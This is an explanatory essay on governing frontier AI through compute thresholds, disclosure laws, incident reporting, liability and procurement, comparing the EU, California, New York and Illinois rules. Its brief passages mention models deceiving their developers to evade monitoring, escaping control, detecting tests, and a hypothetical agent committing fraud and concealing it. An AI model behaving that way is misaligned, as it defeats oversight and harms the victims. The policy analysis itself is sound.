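# Governing frontier AI without matching developers' technical expertise: compute thresholds, disclosure, incident reports, liability and procurement

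## What governments ask of AI developers, and what they must know to ask it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. One model can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build them, and for years those companies decided for themselves what to test, what to publish and what to tell the authorities. Legislators have begun to change that. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, California's law followed in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

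Officials who write or enforce such laws are at a disadvantage because they know less about a developer's systems than the developer does. The developer holds the model, including its weights, the numerical values set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It also holds its own test results and the records of what went wrong, and it employs many of the people who could explain any of this. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side has information that matters to the other but that the other cannot easily get.

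Giving governments the developers' files would close only part of the knowledge gap between them. An official with a thousand pages of test results still has to judge whether the tests were hard enough, and that takes a specialist. Governments therefore often rely on developers for the knowledge they need to govern them, a reliance called technical dependence.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, opens with findings that the major developers already publish safety documents voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, its present form, contains nearly the same sentence.

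Governments can also depend on developers at an earlier stage, when deciding what the rules should be. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI proposed that Congress write the recent and pending state laws into federal law, then bar the states from making their own. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing. A company's proposal for its own regulation may be a good one, but an official without independent knowledge has trouble telling which parts serve the public and which serve the company.

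### Five tools that ordinary officials can operate

Some governments are trying to hire specialists, but they can also choose instruments that their existing staff can use. A low-expertise tool is a legal or contractual instrument that officials can apply without judging a model's technical properties themselves. Five such tools are in use or under discussion for frontier AI.

| Tool | What the developer must do | What an official must be able to do | Who still supplies the technical knowledge |
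|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Count the arithmetic operations that went into training, and accept extra duties above a set number | Read a number and compare it with the one in the law | The developer, who does the counting, and the specialists who advised on where to set the number |
| Mandatory transparency report | Publish how it assesses and limits severe risks, and what it found for each new model | Read a report and compare the company's conduct with it | The developer's safety staff, and later any auditor or researcher able to read the report critically |
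| Incident report | Notify an agency within a deadline when something serious goes wrong | Receive a notice and decide whom to alert | The developer's staff, who must recognise the event for what it is, and then any investigators |
| Liability | Pay for, or put right, harm it has caused | Weigh evidence in court | Expert witnesses, after the harm |
| Procurement condition | Meet a requirement in order to sell to the government | Write a contract term and enforce it | The supplier, and whoever tests the product for the agency |

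As the last column shows, every tool still requires expertise, but in another place or at a later time. The statutes show in some detail where that expertise is needed.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The three American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Comparing a model's total with the threshold is easy, but calculating the total is harder, because all three laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training by which a developer adapts an existing model. Someone must decide which rounds to count, and the developer has the logs. In its guidance on the New York law, the National Law Review advises companies to prepare a memorandum recording their "computing assumptions", which suggests that developers do the calculation themselves. California's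 legislators seem to have recognized the difficulty, since they told the state's Department of Technology, which will review the definitions every year, to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. Compute is also only a proxy for danger, which is hard to measure directly, and specialists dispute how closely the two are related.

Developers must disclose information in two main documents. A safety framework (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework") explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. A transparency report is published with each new model and covers its uses, its limits and, for the largest companies, the results of the risk assessments. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside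 the company before outsiders have access to it. The company decides what to say on each subject, but a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act. An attorney general can therefore bring a case by comparing what a company promised with what it did, without needing to know what a safe model looks like.

Someone has to judge whether a developer's promise was adequate in the first place. New York plans to get help with this from a new centre at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with the state's AI office to review the frameworks that companies submit. The site puts the centre's funding at $55 million in donations and capital.

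An incident report asks little of the person who receives it. The reporting form in California and New York has room for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. The hard part comes earlier, inside the company, when an employee has to decide whether an event fits the legal definition. The three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

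- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

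The first three depend largely on visible harm. To apply the fourth, the developer's staff must make a technical judgement against a deadline. The National Law Review notes that an inaccurate answer or an ordinary malfunction does not automatically count, and it recommends that companies write down how they reached their conclusion.

Liability postpones the technical question until someone has suffered harm. In a negligence case, for instance, a court decides whether the company took reasonable care, and each side brings experts to argue the point before a judge or jury who may know nothing about machine learning. The three new state laws leave negligence law as it was. They preserve legal duties that exist elsewhere, and the New York and Illinois acts create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue for a breach of either act. Under New York's penalty section, in the New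 York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A court would then have to determine what caused the harm, again with help from experts.

As a customer, a government agency might buy a model only from a supplier that agrees to report failures or allow outside testing. Contract officers write similar terms for many goods they could not build themselves. They still need to find out which terms are worth having and whether the delivered product meets them, and the supplier is usually the easiest source of that information. Contract terms can also affect how state law applies. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a clause that a federal agency negotiates could displace part of the law for that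 company.

### Three tests

Whether these tools are good enough depends on what one wants from them, and three qualities matter most.

A precise regulatory tool catches the risky cases and spares the harmless ones. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes every model trained with less computing, whatever it can do, and includes every general-purpose model above the line, even any that turn out to be harmless. California's legislators acknowledged the first problem in their findings, where they warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

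Adaptability means how quickly somebody can change a tool that no longer fits, which depends largely on who has the power to change it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature would have to pass them. New York gave its regulator more discretion. The state's AI office may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026).

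Then there is response to new risks, which is whether a tool works on a failure that its authors did not imagine. This differs from adaptability because the question is what happens the first time, before anyone has had a chance to amend anything. The state laws define catastrophic risk with a number and a list. The number is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The list has three kinds of conduct by a model:

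- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A harm that built up across thousands of small incidents would fall outside that definition, however large the total. A general duty to take reasonable care could cover such a case because it isn't limited to a list, but a company would find it harder to know in advance what it had to do.

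### The main laws in December 2026

Four laws put most of these ideas into practice. The oldest is the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to Center Forward (2026), a policy organisation, California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on July 6, 2026.

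In the table, "frontier developer" means anyone who trains or starts to train a model above the state's compute threshold. "Large developer" means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Compute and revenue thresholds | Documents required | Incident deadline | Audits | Penalties | Enforcing body | Start date |
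|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Above 10²⁵ operations the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties; no revenue threshold | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; for systemic-risk models, also evaluations and risk assessment | "Without undue delay", for serious incidents with systemic-risk models | No compulsory outside audit; the Commission may evaluate a model itself | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
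| SB 53, California Legislature | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; for large developers, also a safety framework and regular summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
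| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None required | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
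| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a published audit report from large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly independent audit of large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; reports go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

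The state laws are similar because legislators copied from one another. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's first version differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the California, New York and Illinois acts appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers them a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also rely on published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS.

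A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still report incidents and publish a short transparency report covering such things as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers, those above that line, must also write a framework and summarise their risk assessments. The main penalty clauses in all three states also name only large developers.

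Deadlines for reporting incidents differ in length and in when they start. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), so a company may have to report before it finishes investigating. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed number of days, but the accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

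Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Under its act, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's framework and disclosure section, and sees unredacted versions of everything the company has published. The public gets a redacted report. State officials can also ask for access, but the company may withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive material from them too, so the auditor may know more than the government.

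The state bodies that receive the reports were all created for other purposes. California's and Illinois's are emergency-management agencies, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. New York has so far built the most new institutions around its law. The department now houses the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), with an online portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their acts.

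The three state laws have no federal equivalent. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who surveyed the field in November 2026, describes federal policy as largely voluntary and led by industry. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but none of those bills has become law. All three state laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, once the state agency has designated one that is at least substantially equivalent.

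## The case for requiring disclosure first

Advocates of requiring disclosure first start from a problem of timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes its description of the problem from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which calls it an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits may be unprepared if capabilities jump, and by then it may be too late to prevent some harms.

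In mid-2025 the evidence of harm from AI was uneven. Nobody doubted that people used AI for scams and fake intimate images. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was only partial, and experts disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away. By November 2026 the evidence had changed somewhat. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, pointed to models that had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission. That is a reason to act, but legislators can't learn from it which safeguards work, and Ziosi still warned that a premature response could entrench policies that don't.

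Both papers recommend laws that make developers produce evidence, an approach they call "trust but verify". The government trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do so that others can check it. A legislator who is unsure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can still vote for such a law, because the information will be useful either way.

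Requiring disclosure should also be fairly cheap. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, though they hadn't shared much of it voluntarily. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

The historical argument for disclosure comes from tobacco and oil. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly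 don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they argue that the public does badly when the people who know most about a risk also sell the product. The tobacco case also shows the limits of disclosure. The companies succeeded in casting doubt on evidence that independent scientists had already published, so publication alone would not have been enough.

### Why California dropped the stronger duties

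California had first tried to require safety directly. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers put safeguards in place before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

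Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Above all, he wanted a law based on empirical study of where the technology was heading. He said in the veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he then commissioned the working group that produced the California Report.

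Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 on the group's recommendations. The law requires developers to describe their safety measures but sets no standard for those measures. The clearest change from SB 1047 concerns shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas the committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could. The same amendments would have introduced yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law leaves these out. Wiener's office also stressed in a September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

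Politics presumably had something to do with the move from SB 1047 to the lighter SB 53, since the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed even SB 53. But there is also a reason of principle. To enforce a ban on unreasonable risk, state officials have to decide how much risk a model poses and how much is reasonable. SB 1047 would have created a board to help with such questions. Under SB 53, the Attorney General's office mostly has to determine whether a company did what it said it would, which is closer to ordinary legal work. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, since both bills select developers by training compute.

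### Regulating the plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) developed a theory of this kind of law in *Management-Based Regulation*, long before anyone needed it for AI. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing results, and classify rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes the action, for example by requiring a factory to fit a certain filter. A performance-based rule prescribes the result, for example by limiting chimney emissions. A management-based rule requires the company to plan by identifying its own hazards, deciding how to control them, writing down the procedures and checking that they work.

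The best kind of regulation depends on how easily the government can measure results and on how much companies differ from one another and change over time. If results are easy to measure, the government can set a target and let each company find the cheapest way to reach it. If companies do much the same thing with stable technology, the government can work out a good method once and require everyone to use it. If results are hard to measure and companies differ or keep changing, the government can't write either kind of rule well. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based regulation is strongest in that situation.

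Meat inspection shows how this works. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method called "poke and sniff", which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to analyse their own processes instead. Each plant had to find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and record what it did when something exceeded the limit. The department did not choose the limits or approve the plans in advance, but its inspectors could read the records and take samples.

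A well-run plant would do some of this anyway, because food poisoning drives customers away. Coglianese and Lazer argue for compulsion because looking for hazards costs money, and a company that expects little private gain from looking won't bother. Once the law forces it to look, it may find improvements that pay for themselves. Others will benefit the public at the company's expense, so the regulator may also have to require the company to carry out its plan.

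Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well. Officials can hardly measure safety by counting the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent. They could use test results instead, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. The companies are few and build similar products, so at any given time they are probably more alike than meat plants are, but their technology keeps changing. A method designed around training, for instance, would have missed much of the progress that developers made in 2024 and 2025 by using more computing power while a model runs.

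Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory directly to AI. They compare a management-based rule to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but protects passers-by only while somebody holds it. In their account, the company's own managers and engineers hold the leash, and the law's purpose is to make sure they don't let go.

A meat inspector can send a sample to a laboratory, but an official reading a published safety framework cannot use it to test the model, so somebody else has to do the testing.

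### From a company's promise to a legal duty

To put the theory into practice, the law names a subject that a company's safety framework must address, such as the level of capability at which the company would consider a model dangerous. The company then writes its own rule. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

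Anthropic was acting voluntarily. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Under SB 53, a large developer that does so does break the law. An official can read the policy on the company's website, but checking whether the company followed it can be harder because the company's own tests may determine whether a model reached the danger level.

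A legislature can require companies to write plans without requiring them to publish or follow them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, requires companies to plan how to use less of those chemicals, but they don't have to follow the plans, and the public can't see them. The hope is that managers will find savings they like as they plan. In SB 53, California's legislators required companies to publish their plans and follow them, and the law's supporters expect publication to help in three ways.

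If companies publish their safety documents, experts outside government will read them at no cost to the state. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies should usually disclose to the public as well as to a regulator, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice technological harms, especially when public agencies are short of resources. Public documents do give less detail. A press release from Wiener's office contrasts California's approach with that of the EU, where companies send their safety plans privately to a government agency, but concedes that California's public disclosures are "more high level". Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. Outside experts also need permission to test the models themselves. Companies' terms of service have often prohibited safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers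 and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for it.

Supporters also expect companies to copy one another's better practices. If everyone can compare frameworks, a company with weaker precautions will attract questions, and Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top". A law helps because it also applies to competitors. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments, and Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn these into a common minimum standard, so that a careful company would not lose out to one that quietly dropped its commitments. This prediction will be difficult to test. Bommasani and colleagues admit that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect.

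The third effect is legal. The July 2025 bill prohibited large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they managed it, and required them to keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years. Under a rule like that, a company that stressed doubt in public while its own researchers were finding danger, as the tobacco companies did, would create evidence against itself. A lawyer can compare a public statement with an internal memo without knowing how to build AI models.

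### Employees as a source of information

A lawyer can't ask for a memo without knowing that it exists. Whistleblower protection, which forbids a company to punish staff who report wrongdoing, is probably the cheapest way for a government to learn what it doesn't know to ask about, because the experts making the reports already work for the developer. California's Attorney General already ran a hotline for reports of lawbreaking by companies, so the state did not need to build a technical office to receive reports about AI developers.

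Current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked for more whistleblower protection in a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Existing laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and much of what might worry an AI researcher was legal. The July bill addressed this gap by covering employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk or that it had violated the act's disclosure rules. The bill the legislature passed in September still protected employees who revealed critical risks or violations.

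The July bill barred companies from using contracts to silence staff. It also required them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who had used it. Outside firms that assessed risks for a developer could also report what they found. If an employee showed that a report had contributed to action against them, such as dismissal, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

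An office without specialists can more easily investigate a report that a company broke its safety framework than a report that a model is dangerous. If an employee says that the company skipped a test the framework promised before release, an investigator can ask for the test records, and if there aren't any, the matter is fairly simple. If an employee says that a model is dangerous even though the company fully followed its framework, the government faces the technical question it was hoping to avoid. Binding frameworks therefore make whistleblowing more useful to such an office, because they turn some disputes about safety into disputes about whether a company kept its word. This still depends on an employee who notices the problem and will risk a career to report it.

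### What if a company sets itself an easy standard?

A company that writes its own rules can write weak ones, and penalties for breaking them may even encourage this, since weak rules are easier to keep. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* makes a broader complaint in response to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who preferred to let "the current companies define reasonable boundaries". Digital platforms had that freedom for 20 years, and Brookings blames it for invasions of privacy, market concentration and the spread of misinformation. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that advance the public's goals unless the regulator can get them to take those goals seriously.

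Supporters can fairly answer that the Brookings criticism is aimed at self-regulation without a law behind it. Under SB 53, reporters and rival companies can compare developers' published frameworks and point out what a weak one is missing. Some scholars call the pursuit of openness without real change "transparency washing", and Bommasani and colleagues respond that disclosure should be public and that governments should have a concrete plan for using what they learn. California has made disclosure public, but its yearly review of the act's definitions is only a small part of such a plan.

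The other reply is that disclosure is a beginning. Ziosi writes that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and expects California to strengthen its means of evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A legislature with two or three years of frameworks and incident reports to draw on should write better rules than one that had to guess in 2024. This seems right, but later rules can take a long time. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars only in 1968. Bommasani and colleagues cite this history and say that society has a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. They also note that weak federal tobacco rules overrode stronger state efforts. The federal law that OpenAI has proposed would leave the next step on AI to Congress alone.

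The case for requiring disclosure first depends on assumptions that a statute can't guarantee. One is that companies' frameworks are specific enough for someone to tell when a company has violated them. If a company promises only "appropriate measures," an attorney general has no standard to compare its conduct with, and a whistleblower has no clear violation to report.

Disclosure also requires enough capable readers who don't depend on the developers, and those people are in demand. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, from the Carnegie report's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the Carnegie report's writers, instead joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. Companies must also care what such readers say, whether because they fear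 losing customers and staff or because they expect the legislature to act on the criticism.

The case for requiring disclosure first depends most on the assumption that danger will appear in small ways, such as a worrying test result or a failure that hurts nobody, before it appears in large ones. It also depends on legislators responding in time. If the first clear evidence is a catastrophe, the government will have had nothing stronger than companies' published plans in place to prevent it.

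## The case against writing technical rules in advance

A disclosure law lets officials put off deciding what makes a model safe. Some critics think officials shouldn't try to decide this in advance, because they know too little to write good technical rules. These critics disagree about the alternative. Some want courts to decide, after a model has hurt somebody, whether the developer should pay damages. Others want companies or specialist private bodies to set the standards, and some of them would protect developers from lawsuits in return.

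### When a company knows its own risks best

An official who writes one safety rule for a whole industry will ask too much of some companies and too little of others. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use what it knows about its own product, and to take any precaution that costs less than it saves in expected damages. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when this argument for liability holds by comparing liability with direct regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

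Frontier AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability over rules written in advance. But liability may be less suited to the very large harms that worry legislators, because a company can't lose more than it owns. It may also be less suited to harms that are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

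It is unclear whether regulation or liability costs more to run. Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. But there are only a few frontier developers to supervise, and lawsuits are expensive. About half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, according to estimates that Dean Ball cites in his argument against liability. Under a federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries without a lawsuit, about 85% reaches them.

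Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he put the argument into mathematics. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the company makes *x + p(x)h* as small as possible. But a company with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, will minimise something else:

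*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

The term *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims might not sue, or the company can't pay in full, it will act as though the accident were less serious than it is.

### A company that can't pay

Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 million of harm on average, so society's net gain is $20 million. Whether the company takes the precaution depends on how much doing so reduces the damages it expects to pay.

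| Company's position | Expected damages saved | Does it spend the $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 billion, certain to face a lawsuit | $50 million | Yes |
| Can pay $6 billion, certain to face a lawsuit | $30 million | It breaks even |
| Can pay $2 billion, certain to face a lawsuit | $10 million | No |
| Can pay $10 billion, even chance of a lawsuit | $25 million | No |

The company with $2 billion may fully understand the risk and still refuse, because other people would bear most of the loss. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk uses a figure of $1 billion for property damage. If that were the worst harm, the same company could pay all of it. Liability can therefore work well for accidents that a developer would survive but badly for those that would bankrupt it.

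A regulator could order the precaution, and the company's assets would no longer matter. But the regulator has to know that the precaution is worth its cost. An accident at a second company might do only $4 billion of harm. For that company, the precaution would prevent $20 million of harm on average, $10 million less than it costs. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the average harm across companies but can't tell one company from another. The average here is $7 billion, so the regulator would make both companies buy the precaution, and the safer one would spend $10 million more than the value of the harm prevented.

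His solution in most cases is to use both tools. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if nobody could sue, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. If companies have too few assets, or victims sue too rarely, liability won't push any company beyond the minimum.

The basic model also assumes that developers judge their own risks correctly. They may not, and those that most underestimate the danger will be the keenest to release their models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. The threat of damages doesn't much deter a company that wrongly believes it will never have to pay them.

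### Weil's case for making developers pay

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks disagreement about AI's dangers strengthens the case for liability. A legislature can't easily impose expensive precautions while experts dispute whether the risk is enormous or negligible. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that a liability rule doesn't require legislators to settle that dispute first, because what each developer pays will depend on how much harm its models turn out to cause.

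Weil wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the usual rule, negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts tend to interpret narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built a system that nobody knew how to control reliably.

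Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, shows how a court might apply strict liability without much technical knowledge. Suppose a user innocently tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under existing law, the victims would have to prove that the developer should have taken a precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be unlawful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

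Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and many people doubt that an AI system knows or intends anything. Under the bill, if a judge or jury would infer intent from a human's behaviour, they presume the same intent in an AI system that behaves the same way, unless the developer can rebut the presumption. Jurors can make this inference without knowing how the model was trained.

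Strict liability still can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. Weil proposed a remedy in an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that show the developer also risked an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while still solvent.

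In the earlier example, suppose the flaw that creates the 1% chance of a $10 billion harm also creates a 10% chance of a $20 million accident, and the same precaution halves both chances. The company has only $2 billion, so it would leave $8 billion of the catastrophe unpaid, or $80 million of expected harm. To charge the company for that, a court would add $800 million to the award for the smaller accident, since that accident has a 10% chance of happening. The precaution would then save the company, on average, $41 million on small accidents and $10 million on the catastrophe. The $51 million total equals the average harm the precaution prevents and exceeds its $30 million cost, so the company would pay for it.

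The calculation works only if the court knows how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and that the two accidents have the same cause. Experts disagree on these forecasts, and liability was supposed to make them unnecessary. A court would at least have a real accident to study, which a legislature writing a rule in advance does not. But the remedy, like disclosure, depends on small failures coming before the large one.

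Weil would combine punitive damages with a duty to carry insurance. If an insurer covered the $8 billion that the company couldn't pay, the precaution would cut the insurer's expected payout from $80 million to $40 million. An insurer that knew this could lower its premium by the difference, and the precaution would again be worth buying. The United States has required insurance for civilian nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Van der Merwe and colleagues see promise in the idea, partly because a premium is a more definite cost than a possible lawsuit years away. They also point out that insurers normally cap what they will pay and may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe. The insurer would also have to judge whether a developer's precautions were any good.

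### Liability in a supporting part

Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing frontier AI, and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Companies can pay only so much, and judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or socially undesirable. Some harms, such as election interference, don't amount to an injury or property damage for which anyone can easily sue. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle, so judges get few chances to say what reasonable care requires.

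Liability can also make the information asymmetry worse. Under negligence law, a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document their risks, or could treat such records as evidence that the company took care. This is a good reason to combine liability with the disclosure laws, since a developer that must assess its risks and publish the results can't protect itself so easily by not investigating.

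They would still keep liability even if a good regulator existed. A court can consider a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than one agency. Courts also usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defense. A developer that meets every official requirement but ignores a safety practice its competitors follow could still lose a lawsuit, so it has a reason to do more than the minimum.

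### Private standards in exchange for protection

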